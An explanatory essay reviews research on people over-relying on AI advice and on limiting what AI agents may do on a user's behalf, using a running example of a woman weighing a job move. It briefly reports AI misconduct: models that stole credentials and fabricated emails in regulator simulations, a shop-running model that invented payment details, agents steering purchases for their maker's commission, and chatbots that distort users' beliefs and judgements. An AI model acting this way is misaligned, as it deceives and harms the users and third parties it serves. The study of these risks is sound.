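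Suppose her chatbot recommends staying whether she asks about going or staying. When she writes that she has already accepted, it advises her to keep the new job. When she adds the carer to the original account, it still tells her to stay, in almost the same words. She has good reason to disregard this advice. In one reply, however, the chatbot points out that she hasn't asked whether the employer would let her start in the spring, which would give her father time to get used to a carer while she is still nearby. She can check that with a phone call, so it doesn't matter how the chatbot came to suggest it.

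## Guarding against handing over more judgement than intended

Ana has good reason to disregard her chatbot's verdict on the job, but she could still end up following it. On Monday she asks it about train fares. On Wednesday she pastes in the contract and asks whether the notice period is normal, and on Friday she asks for help with a message to her brother. On Sunday night, tired of the subject, she types "So what do I do?" and is relieved to get an answer. No request was much bigger than the last, but over the week she has moved from decision support to deference without deciding to.

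*Over-reliance* means following a system more than its accuracy or its knowledge of the person's values justifies. Someone who follows nearly all the advice they get isn't necessarily over-relying, because the advice may be good. To demonstrate over-reliance, researchers need cases where they know the advice is wrong, and they seldom know this about personal decisions.

### How a request for input becomes deference

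Shaw and Nave (2026), two psychologists at the Wharton School, solved that problem by using puzzles. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they distinguish *cognitive offloading* from *cognitive surrender*. Offloading means deliberately giving a tool a discrete task, such as a sum on a calculator. In surrender, a person stops evaluating the answer and adopts the AI's judgment as their own. Ana offloads when the chatbot adds up a year of train fares, but she surrenders if she decides to stay and can give no reason except that the chatbot explained it well.

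Shaw and Nave's three experiments had 1,372 participants and used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents but costs five. Participants with access to a chatbot could ignore it, but they consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. The researchers had secretly instructed it to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when its answers were right, and 15 points less accurate when its answers were wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after mistakes.

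Whether this is alarming depends on how often the chatbot is right. If it is right with probability *q*, having access to it changes average accuracy by

$$25q - 15(1-q) = 40q - 15$$

percentage points, which is a gain whenever *q* is above 37.5%. A current chatbot would almost certainly solve most puzzles like these, so a person who accepted every answer unread would do well. But nobody can give Ana a *q* for "Should I stay near my father?"

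Following AI advice is usually rational, which makes over-reliance hard to study. The experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) therefore offered participants advice that was usually wrong. The advice made them less willing to answer "I don't know", even though they stood to gain from being accurate. In a value-laden choice, "I don't know yet" is often the most accurate answer. A confident paragraph from an AI could make Ana feel sure before she has thought about what those years near her father are worth to her.

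Agreeing is also less work. Ana can accept a finished recommendation without doing anything, but she has to come up with her own reasons to reject it. Shaw and Nave found more surrender to AI among people who trusted it more and among those less inclined to effortful thinking.

Surrendering judgement to AI may also lead people to surrender more of it. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students' own accounts, describes some students who stopped evaluating what the AI produced and then came to rely on it more. When two of them got stuck, they turned to more AI. One got a concise explanation of the problem from a different model, but admitted having been unable to work the problem out alone. A few such accounts can't show how common this is. Unlike a programmer whose code doesn't run, Ana would also get no error message.

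### Whether people act on personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tried to measure how many people follow a chatbot's personal advice, which the survey of American internet users couldn't show. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK and had each talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers ran the health, career and relationship conversations in eight versions, varying whether the model had safety-oriented instructions, whether it had to give actionable advice, and whether it had the participant's personal details. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back to report what they had done and how they felt.

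Of those who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, which also received suggestions, 59.5% said the same. Much of the higher figure may therefore reflect a general willingness to follow suggestions, or to say one has.

Luettgau and colleagues measured the stakes by having language models grade how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was. More than 60% of people who received high-stakes or very high-stakes advice said they had followed it, and there was no clear difference between low and high stakes. The researchers conclude that people don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences, which is slightly too strong. The estimate was that people followed advice less often at higher stakes, and its 95% interval (−0.17 to 0.01) only just included zero, so people may have adjusted a little.

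Taking more turns, asking more questions and raising more objections also made no detectable difference to whether participants followed the chatbot's advice. The researchers had told everyone that the advice came from a language model and to treat it with caution. When the model had participants' personal details, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The advice did little to improve how people felt. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal issue scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than the hobby group. At follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with plausible values from −0.07 to 0.04. People who followed their advice felt better than those who didn't, but the same was true of hobby tips in the hobby group.

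General well-being is a crude measure of whether advice helped, though. Someone who finally books a hearing test may benefit a great deal without being in a better mood two weeks later. The trial also compared one AI conversation with another, so it can't show how talking to a friend would have compared. Many participants who followed the advice may have weighed it and found it sensible rather than deferring to it. On manual review, the researchers judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and their software had blocked those before participants could read them.

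### What real conversations contain

A single 20-minute session reveals little about people who repeatedly return to a chatbot during a crisis. Researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group looked for such cases in ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026).

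In the study, people are *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the study measured only the potential for each kind of harm. By this standard, a visit to the doctor also has potential for disempowerment, because the doctor knows more than the patient and controls the prescriptions. Whether the patient is worse off depends on what the doctor does. The rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

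| Measure | What it covers | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The AI could lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user hands moral judgments to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands value-laden decisions or actions to the AI | The user outsources many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

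All three could happen to Ana in milder forms. The chatbot might assure her that her brother resents her, which it can't know. It might tell her that a good daughter stays, and she might accept this as her own view. Or it might write the email turning down the job, and she might send it unchanged.

Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each measure. The problem was also concentrated in personal subjects, where people's own values matter most. Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software development. (A chart in Anthropic's summary puts relationships at about 9.5%.)

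Users in these conversations usually took an active part, asking for verdicts and scripts ("am I wrong?", "what should I say?"), and they usually accepted the reply. Some treated Claude as an authority that knew better than they did, most often as an expert or mentor. Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 3,900 conversations, but the more a user deferred to Claude, the more often the transcript contained signs of actual harm.

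In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was below average when the transcript suggested that the user had already made a judgment or taken an action at odds with their values. It was still above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still believed them.

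The evidence of regret comes mainly from users who sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back upset. The software's summaries of these cases include phrases like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are illustrations and not users' exact words. Signs that someone had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600, and signs that someone had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048%. The true rates could be higher, because people who regret a message may never tell Claude.

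The severe rates are also uncertain because Claude Opus 4.5, which graded the conversations, may have made mistakes. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a loose test, because software that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Very rare events are also easy to overcount. Severe action distortion at 1 in 6,000 comes to about 250 of the 1.5 million conversations. If Claude wrongly gave that label to one ordinary conversation in 10,000, about 150 of the 250 would be mistakes. A flagged conversation may also have done no harm, for example if the user had already talked to three friends and the AI's draft said exactly what the user meant.

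Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which scores possible replies during a chatbot's training. They used 360 invented conversations designed to prompt a chatbot to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring replies neither reduced this behaviour nor increased it much, so this part of training seems to do little to discourage it.

### Repeated use and personalisation

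People may rely on a chatbot more because they have grown used to it, or because it knows more about them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, was designed to separate these influences. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered nothing between days for one group, had summaries of earlier conversations for another, and for the rest had a profile based on a long questionnaire that everyone had filled in beforehand.

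Repetition seems to have mattered more than personalisation. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by, rated it as more competent and useful, and said they were more likely to act on its advice. The last of these rose by about 0.08 standard deviations a session, or roughly 0.3 between the first day and the fifth, which is small but took less than a week. However, the trial had no group without AI. The topic also changed each day, and about a tenth of participants dropped out, perhaps because they liked the chatbot least. The changing topics or the dropouts could account for some of the increase.

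Personalisation didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot or feel more regret. After the final session, participants had to think of unusual uses for a household object, with AI suggestions that included some impossible ones. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. This is the trial's most direct test of over-reliance, but the task is very different from making a decision about a marriage.

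On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive when it seems to know someone it has only just met. But the chatbot that used summaries of earlier conversations had none to use that day, and its advice was almost as unwelcome. The likelier cause seems to be the instructions about how to personalise, which the researchers note were the same for both personalised versions. The questionnaire group partly caught up over the following days.

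The trial's most worrying result is that, after five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. In the group without personalisation and the group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations, people had also become less comfortable asking humans than before the trial. Ana rang her brother and learned what he would lose and what would make it bearable. If a few weeks with a chatbot had made that call feel harder, she might have missed her most useful information.

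### Whether people lose the skill of deciding

Árvai argued that people who let AI decide lose practice at deciding. To test this, researchers would need to spend several months following people who use AI for their decisions and people who don't, then have both groups make a decision unaided. None of the studies described so far did this. Shaw and Nave measured how people answered while the chatbot was available, not how well they reasoned afterwards. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents their findings as important for anyone who manages people, but the experiments used reasoning puzzles rather than decisions about people's careers.

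Some shorter or narrower evidence gives Árvai's view some support. The chess players who were shown the best move made more mistakes on the moves that followed, though that effect concerned a single game. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues on endoscopy, in which doctors became worse at working unaided after repeatedly deferring to AI. However, spotting an abnormality on a screen is a skill with a right answer, and it may fade differently from the ability to work out what one wants.

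Longer studies of chatbot use have mostly not measured whether people hand over more judgement than they intend. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) includes four weeks of daily conversations, some of them about careers and relationships, but its scales cover depression, anxiety, loneliness and social connection. The five-week *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) included questions about whether people relied on AI for important decisions and whether they had lost autonomy. The answers are useful but limited, because people may not notice that they have lost a skill, or may feel dependent while still making good decisions.

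The skill is also hard to score, since a value-laden choice has no agreed right answer. Researchers could examine how people decide, for instance whether they follow the steps Árvai describes and choose in line with what they had said mattered to them. Because chatbots are so widely used, it would be hard to find a comparison group willing to avoid them for half a year.

Losing a skill isn't always worth worrying about. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. In their view, the loss matters only when a person needs the skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. Few people would be worse off for forgetting how to compare train fares by hand. Weighing a parent's company against a career is much closer to the kind of skill Sharma and colleagues mean. Árvai's claim about that skill may well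 be right, but so far it rests on plausibility and on evidence from other tasks.

### When deferring is reasonable

Choosing to defer can itself be autonomous. A man who has just lost his wife may ask his sister to plan the funeral because he trusts her and can't face doing it himself, and nobody would say she had taken over his life. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference isn't disempowering in itself. They are concerned about people who defer without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

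This reply works well for someone who decides to let an app choose the family's dinners for a month and then reviews the result. It is less convincing for Ana, who asked a question on Sunday night because she was tired and then found that the matter felt settled. She never chose to defer, and she didn't know whose values would replace hers. The users who demanded scripts from Claude did ask for them, but some were grieving or having a breakdown, and what they wanted that evening may differ from what they would have agreed to when calmer.

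A second reply is that many people can't pay for a professional or would have to wait months to see one. For them, the realistic alternative may be an internet forum. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked language models' advice on well-being above the top-voted advice on Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness and warmth. This is a fair comparison for someone with no money to spend, though it doesn't show that the models match a counsellor. The experts also judged the advice only as text. When Luettgau and colleagues followed people who had received such advice, they found no lasting gain in well-being compared with a chat about hobbies.

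AI advice is more valuable to people who have no other adviser, but over-reliance is also more dangerous for them because nobody else can contradict a bad answer. About a quarter of Claude users who showed moderate or severe dependence seemed to have no working support from other people. Telling them to stop using the chatbot would leave them with less help. It would be more useful if the chatbot also helped them find a person to turn to.

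Human advisers mislead people too. An estate agent earns a commission if the buyer says yes, and a mother may have her own reasons for wanting her son to live nearby. Relatives guess a patient's wishes wrongly about a third of the time, and the strangers in the donation experiment almost never challenged the person they were advising. But people often know what a human adviser wants, such as the agent's commission, and can discount the advice accordingly. Ana, by contrast, had to ask her chatbot the same question in several forms before she could see which way its answers leaned.

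### Habits that leave something to check

Deference is hard to notice while it is happening, so the most useful habits leave a record. Before she opens the chatbot, Ana can write down which way she leans, how strongly, and why. Her note might say, "Go, 60–40. The work is better and Dad says he'd cope." After the conversation, she can write a second note, compare the two, and look for the reason behind any change. A new fact, such as the price of a carer, is a good reason to change her mind. If she finds only that the reply was persuasive, she should wait a few days before acting.

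No published trial seems to have tested whether this habit protects people from over-reliance. Sim and colleagues' study in Singapore does show what a first answer can reveal. Because participants recorded their choice about resuscitation before they saw the AI agent's recommendation, the results show how often they gave way when it disagreed with them:

$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{times the person switched to the AI's view}}{\text{times the AI disagreed with the person}} = \frac{9}{19} \approx 47\%$$

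If the researchers had asked only at the end, those nine switches would have looked like ordinary agreement. The study can't show whether answering first made people switch less, because everyone answered first.

After ten or so disagreements with the chatbot, Ana could work out how often she changes her mind to agree with it. No single rate is correct, but a rate near zero would suggest that she asks mainly for approval, and one near 100% that she gives her own view no weight once the chatbot objects. The rate should probably be higher for questions about contracts than for questions about her father.

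Another habit is to explain the choice to someone afterwards without looking at the chatbot's text. Ana fails this test if she can give the conclusion but not the reasons, or if she has to reread the text when her friend asks why. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since a fluent person can repeat borrowed reasons convincingly. Ana can look for borrowed reasons by checking which of her reasons appeared in the first note.

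| Habit or safeguard | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Writing down a leaning and reasons first | Makes changes of mind visible, as in Singapore; untested as protection |
| Explaining the choice without the AI's text | Untested |
| Drafting personal messages oneself | Untested; prompted by users' regret over messages that Claude had drafted |
| Asking at least one person before acting | Untested; prompted by the DeepMind trial |
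| Remembering that the advice comes from an AI | Luettgau and colleagues warned everyone, and most still followed it; they had no unwarned group |
| Rewards for accuracy, with feedback on each answer | Shaw and Nave found that these helped somewhat on puzzles, but wrong answers from the AI still reduced accuracy |

Ana can't use the safeguard with the best experimental support, because nobody will tell her afterwards whether she chose correctly. Taking more time may not be enough either, since Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers whether or not they were under time pressure.

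The untested habits take a few minutes each, so Ana doesn't need strong evidence to try them. Two weeks after writing "Go, 60–40", she finds that she leans towards staying and that two of her reasons are new. One is the price of the carer, which she has checked. The other, in the chatbot's words, is that she would never forgive herself for leaving. When she says this aloud to a friend, she realises that she doesn't believe it.

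## Setting limits for an agent that acts on a person's behalf

If a chatbot tells Ana to stay, she can still disagree. An AI agent with access to her email could turn the job down while she was at work, and going over her reasons afterwards wouldn't undo the message. So she has to set limits before an agent starts. These limits and her instructions together make up the agent's *mandate*.

She could tell the agent to check every step with her, but then she might as well do the errand herself. She could also let it do whatever it judged best, or settle on something in between. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's *Second-Order Decisions* (1998) calls settling on something in between a second-order decision, a choice of strategy that spares people a later decision or makes it easier. For example, a dieter who bans dessert has adopted a rule. A shopper who grabs the nearest toothpaste is *picking*,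 or selecting without reasons, and a man who lets his wife choose the car is delegating.

Sunstein, a legal scholar, and Ullmann-Margalit, a philosopher, start from the idea that rational people try to minimise the combined burden of making decisions and making mistakes. Deciding takes time and money, and can bring boredom, anxiety, guilt or fear of regret. A rule takes a lot of thought in advance and very little later. Delegation can take little thought at either stage, because somebody else does the thinking. A mandate for an agent combines rules and delegation, since Ana thinks about the limits beforehand, then hands over the rest.

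They were writing about people and public institutions, which can control a delegate in ways that may not be available when the delegate is software. A friend or relative can often tell from subtle cues whether he may decide or only advise. An AI agent may have to rely almost entirely on its instructions, as the man on the gym's waiting list discovered.

### When an approval is worth the trouble

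The principle of minimising both costs leads to a simple rule for approvals. Let *q* be the chance that the agent's choice differs from the one the person would have made, *d* the chance that a review catches the difference, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is *qL*. With one, the person pays *c* and still suffers the mistakes that slip through, for a total of *c + q(1 − d)L*. The review is worth having when it makes the total smaller, which happens when

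$$q \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose that *q* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.9, and that a review takes three minutes, which Ana values at £1. If the agent might buy the wrong coffee and waste £5, a review saves 0.1 × 0.9 × £5 = £0.45 on average. That is less than £1, so she should let it buy the coffee. If it might book the wrong £300 non-refundable flight, a review saves £27, and she should insist on approving the booking. The break-even loss is

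$$L^{*} = \frac{c}{q \times d} = \frac{£1}{0.09} \approx £11$$

The loss from a mistaken purchase can be smaller or larger than the price. If Ana can cancel the £300 flight free until tomorrow, and she reads the confirmation tonight, a mistake causes her perhaps £5 worth of bother, and the agent can go ahead. But she would lose £120 on a £5-a-month subscription if she failed to notice it for two years, even though it looks as harmless as the coffee. A review would save £10.80.

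How much she reviews at once also matters. If a weekly shop has 40 items, each with a one-in-ten chance of a £5 mistake, the expected loss is £20. Approving every item separately would cost £40 to save £18. Skimming the whole basket might cost £2 and catch only half the mistakes, but it would save £10.

To estimate *q*, Ana could ask the agent to propose purchases for a few weeks without making them, and count how often she would have chosen differently. If she differed on 3 of 30 proposals, her estimate would be 10%, but with so few proposals the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. That puts the break-even loss between about £4 and £55. The £300 non-refundable flight needs approval anywhere in that range, while the £5 coffee is close to the break-even loss only at the bottom of it.

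### Where the arithmetic fails

Many losses have no price for an agent to look up. Suppose a woman's agent declines an invitation to a christening because her calendar shows a dentist's appointment that morning. Declining costs no money, and only she knows that going would have ended a two-year quarrel with her cousin. She can tell without an exact figure that *L* is well over £11, but the agent has no reason to think so.

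A harder problem arises when the person hasn't made up her mind. The rule defines *q* by comparing the agent's choice with her own. If her options are on a par, she has no choice yet to compare with the agent's, so estimating *q* more carefully can't solve the problem.

The rule also fails when somebody else bears the loss. If an agent cancels a stranger's place on a waiting list, the user loses nothing, so *L* is zero and the rule favours delegating. Ana could add other people's losses to *L*, but she would have to know who those people were, and an agent may come across them only halfway through an errand. A user who cared little about strangers would also end up with a rule that let the agent harm them. A flat prohibition works better here, and Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* gives some examples of what to prohibit. It describes a March 2026 paper by the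 Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, which reports that some current models stole other users' credentials and fabricated emails in simulations.

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit point out that prohibitions are blunt. A ban on dogs in restaurants also keeps out the police dog that could find a bomb. But when an agent wrongly stops at a prohibition, its user usually loses some time, whereas wrongly going ahead may cause a stranger a loss that the user can't undo.

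A rule based on average losses can also give too little weight to a rare disaster. Suppose a transfer has one chance in 25,000 of permanently emptying Ana's £20,000 savings account. The expected loss is 80p, and a review that catches nine such mistakes in ten saves 72p on average, so under the rule the review isn't worth doing. Someone who could never replace the money has good reason to review the transfer anyway. Ana could instead keep the agent's spending money in a separate account, which caps the loss without requiring her to approve anything.

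Finally, *d* doesn't stay at 0.9, because someone who has tapped "approve" forty times this week may tap it again without reading. If *d* fell to 0.03, reviewing the £300 flight would save only 90p, less than the £1 it costs. If requests about coffee made Ana less attentive and *d* for flights dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, she would lose £12 of expected protection on each flight. Asking her about fewer things could therefore make her safer. According to Mondaq, the DRCF paper similarly states that where a decision has legal or other significant consequences, businesses must make human involvement more than rubber-stamping.

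Checking an agent's choices can make them worse, and the rule doesn't account for this. The people who judged hotel reviews with an AI's help did worse than the AI alone, partly because they overruled it when it was right. If an agent is better than Ana at spotting a cheap fare, some of the choices she flags as mistakes will be better than her own.

### An agent that could send Ana's acceptance

An agent with access to Ana's email could accept the job in a few seconds. But she is still undecided, so there is no *q* to estimate, and her brother would bear part of the loss, so the agent shouldn't send an answer. Adding an approval button wouldn't make it much safer, because a finished email with "Send?" underneath would let her settle the question with one tap when she is as tired as she was on the Sunday night she last asked a chatbot what to do.

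If she decides to accept, the calculation is straightforward. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent's email contains a mistake, such as the wrong start date, and that fixing it would cost her £1,000. Reading the draft saves her 0.02 × 0.9 × £1,000 = £18 on average, so she should read it.

In the meantime, the agent can help with what Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit call *small steps*, which people often take when a decision involves things they can't easily weigh against each other. One of their examples is a woman who lives with a man before deciding whether to marry him. Ana could have the agent book her a weekend in the new city. But even a short message can be a bigger step than it looks. Asking the employer about a spring start would reveal that she is hesitating, so she should write that message herself.

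Ana may also want the agent to decide so that she doesn't have to. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit accept that people delegate some decisions to avoid responsibility for them, even decisions they would have made correctly. They add that this can be unfair to the delegate, as when one parent leaves the other to deal alone with a child's drinking. It wouldn't be unfair to software, but it wouldn't give Ana much relief either. A sister who made the decision could explain it to their father and share the blame, but if an agent made it, Ana would still have to explain it and take the blame herself.

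### When an agent should hand a case back

An agent told to "ask me if anything important comes up" can do so only if it can tell the important cases from the rest. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a mathematical model in which a person and a machine observe different facts about the same decision. Cases in which the person observes the same facts form one category for that person, and the machine has its own categories.

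One of the paper's examples is a shopping agent that must decide the most its user should pay. An invented travel example shows how the model works. The right maximum fare depends on the purpose of the trip, which the user knows, and on where fares are heading, which the agent knows.

| | Fares steady | Fares about to rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weekend | £100 | £140 |
| Wedding | £200 | £240 |

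Greenwood and colleagues measure a mistake by the square of its size:

$$\text{loss} = (a - f^{*})^2$$

where *a* is the price chosen and *f*\* is the right one. Suppose all four cases are equally common. Deciding alone, the user knows her row but not her column, so she aims for the middle, at £120 or £220. She is always £20 out, for a loss of 400. An agent whose designers want the best average over all four cases aims for the middle of its column, at £150 or £190. It is always £50 out, for a loss of 2,500, and she never uses it.

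Now suppose the designers concentrate on ordinary weekends, and their agent picks £100 or £140 and gets those trips exactly right. It would be £100 out on weddings, a loss of 10,000, but she books those herself. Together, their average loss is 200, half of hers alone. This agent is a good partner despite its terrible record on weddings, while the agent with the better average record is useless to her. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the best partner and the best stand-alone system can be arbitrarily large. They also show that finding the best partner is computationally hard in general, although in their simulations a designer who kept adjusting the system to suit the cases people gave it often ended up with a good one.

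This arrangement works because the user decides which cases to hand over. Greenwood and colleagues don't model the reverse, in which she gives the agent everything and relies on it to return what it can't handle, but their categories show why that is risky. An agent that sees only fares can't tell a wedding from an ordinary weekend, so it must either return both or keep both. If one trip in fifty is a wedding, the agent's average loss is 10,000 ÷ 50 = 200, which is still lower than the user's 400. Judged by average loss, the agent should keep every trip, including the weddings it will get badly wrong.

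To solve this problem, the user has to tell the agent what the trip is for, or reserve a category of decisions that both can recognise, such as any trip involving family. Better knowledge of fares wouldn't solve it. The model also requires each case to have one correct action, and a hard choice doesn't have one.

How a user words a limit determines what the agent should do when it lacks a fact. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit distinguish a rule with exceptions from a presumption. "Book the nine o'clock train, except on days when my father has a hospital appointment" is a rule with an exception. If the agent can't see his appointments, it can't tell whether the exception applies, so it has to ask. "Book the nine o'clock train unless you learn that my father has an appointment" is a presumption, and the agent may book the train without knowing whether he has one. A user should choose a presumption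 when a mistake would do little harm, and a rule otherwise.

### What people hand over, and what they say they would

Usage data from Perplexity's Comet browser provide some evidence of what people ask agents to do. The Indian Express reports that researchers examined hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions from July to October 2025. They counted a request as "agentic" only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on another application. Of those requests, 55% were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. These figures count requests, so renaming a file counts as much as cancelling an insurance policy. They also leave out tasks people considered handing over but kept for themselves.

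In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person rated nine of 45 everyday tasks, one from each area of life, by how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do it completely. The scale ran from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

| Area | Average | "None" | "The entire amount" |
|---|---|---|---|
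| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Communication averaged 2.37, close behind travel, and had the largest share of people who wanted to hand over everything, at 25.3%. That is uncomfortable given that some Claude users regretted sending messages the AI had drafted. But the communication average combines messages as different as a reply to a landlord and an apology to a brother.

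Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that people want "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work and the person keeps authority over important steps. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. The paper's coding of the written answers supports this less than one might expect, since about 48% of answers asked the AI to carry out the task and only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. People may have taken that right for granted or not thought about it.

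In the survey, trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of willingness to delegate. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust was associated with a 0.47-point increase in willingness. Participants were also more willing to delegate if they expected to save money or had already used AI for the task, and less willing if they feared a less fulfilling life. Willingness did not detectably depend on how much the task affected the participant's identity or long-term well-being, or the well-being of people they cared about.

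The result doesn't show that people ignore these stakes. Someone who worries about a task's effect on her family may trust an AI less with it, and the analysis would then attribute the difference to trust. The participants were also judging imaginary agents, and nearly two-thirds of them had a positive view of AI. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat people's willingness to use an agent as evidence that using it is wise. The approval rule depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much harm a mistake would do, and a person can trust an agent without knowing either. Mistakes may also harm someone who never took the survey, even though the savings go to the user.

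People's reluctance to use an agent is also a poor guide to setting its limits. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites one survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order, and another in which 60% said they would drop a shopping agent after one mistake. An agent that departs from its user's wishes one time in ten has an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 20 purchases. Most of the users who would drop an agent after one mistake would therefore abandon this one within 20 purchases, even if it was well worth having for buying coffee.

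People can also become more willing to delegate without deciding to. Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, told The Indian Express that people may delegate more and more as companies add agent features to products they already use. For example, someone whose word processor starts answering emails is using an agent without having weighed its risks.

### Whose interests the agent serves

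An agent might also be working partly for someone else. The Competition and Markets Authority enforces consumer and competition law in the UK, and its *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) describes the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant". A company may build an agent to increase sales or keep users engaged, and the agent may steer people towards less suitable products that earn the company more. Personalisation makes this harder to notice, because each user sees different offers and has nothing to compare them with.

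Suppose Ana's agent finds two equally good broadband deals, at £28 and £31 a month, and its maker earns a commission on the second. The agent shows her only the £31 deal. She approves it because it is cheaper than her present one, and pays £36 a year more than she needed to. Her review would almost certainly miss this, because the agent also chose what she would see. Steering can therefore both raise *q* and lower *d*. It also biases the choice in the same direction for every customer, whereas ordinary mistakes may go either way.

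The CMA's report analyses risks and doesn't measure how often steering happens. The experiments that Wheeler and colleagues cite mostly concern competence. When Zhu and colleagues had AI agents negotiate purchases with one another, consumers represented by weaker models were at a systematic financial disadvantage. Anthropic let a model run a small shop for a month, and it invented payment details, sold goods below cost and let people talk it into discounts. These cases show that a loyal agent can still lose money for the person it represents, and that a buyer with a weaker model may pay more for the same thing, but neither shows an agent favouring its maker. The Columbia experiments found that agents can also narrow people's options without any commercial motive.

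To test for steering, researchers could give an agent the same shopping list with and without a commission and compare what it buys. A user can't run that test, but she can ask the agent to show the best options it rejected alongside its choice, and ask whether its maker earns anything from the sale. She can also occasionally search for the same product herself, in a browser the agent doesn't control. If the agent's choices are worse than hers and usually favour the same seller, she has better evidence of steering than the agent's own explanation would give her.

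### Who answers for a purchase or a message

Much of the recent official guidance in the UK concerns businesses. According to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026), the CMA holds that consumer law covers the actions of a business's AI agents just as it covers those of its human staff, and that businesses can be fined for breaking it. If a shop's agent misleads Ana about a refund, the shop can't blame the software. A CMA official quoted in the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* said that businesses remain responsible for what their agents say and do.

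The same goes for banks and other financial firms. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) holds a firm and its senior managers responsible even when another company supplied the AI. The FCA has also asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments that a customer's agent instructs, and what liabilities that would create for them. Ana's bank may therefore have its own view on whether her agent can make payments.

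These rules became more pressing in November 2026, when Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK. The Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that Meta changed its consumer terms after discussions with the CMA and agreed to voluntary monitoring by the privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The article also notes that an agent with access to someone's inbox may process personal data about people who have never used the service. Ana's brother, for example, didn't agree to have an agent read his messages about their father.

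The guidance is much less clear about mistakes by the user's own agent. If Ana asks for one train ticket and her agent buys three, the seller has done nothing wrong. In its example of a shopping agent, the CMA suggests safeguards that include clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. This gives businesses an issue to settle without establishing who pays for Ana's extra tickets. In a joint statement in October 2026, the four regulators asked businesses to consider who is responsible if something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right, according to Lewis Silkin's summary. Responsibility is even harder to trace when several agents are involved.

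A message could leave Ana in a weaker position than a purchase would. If the agent emails "I accept" from her account, the employer has an acceptance that appears to come from her. The employer isn't selling her anything, so consumer law gives her no obvious way to withdraw the acceptance. She might have a complaint against the agent's supplier if it misled her about what the agent would do, but that wouldn't resolve her situation with the employer. Until the law is clearer, she would be prudent to assume she will have to honour or undo whatever her agent does. She should check what the supplier promises in its terms, and keep a copy of her instructions to show what she authorised.

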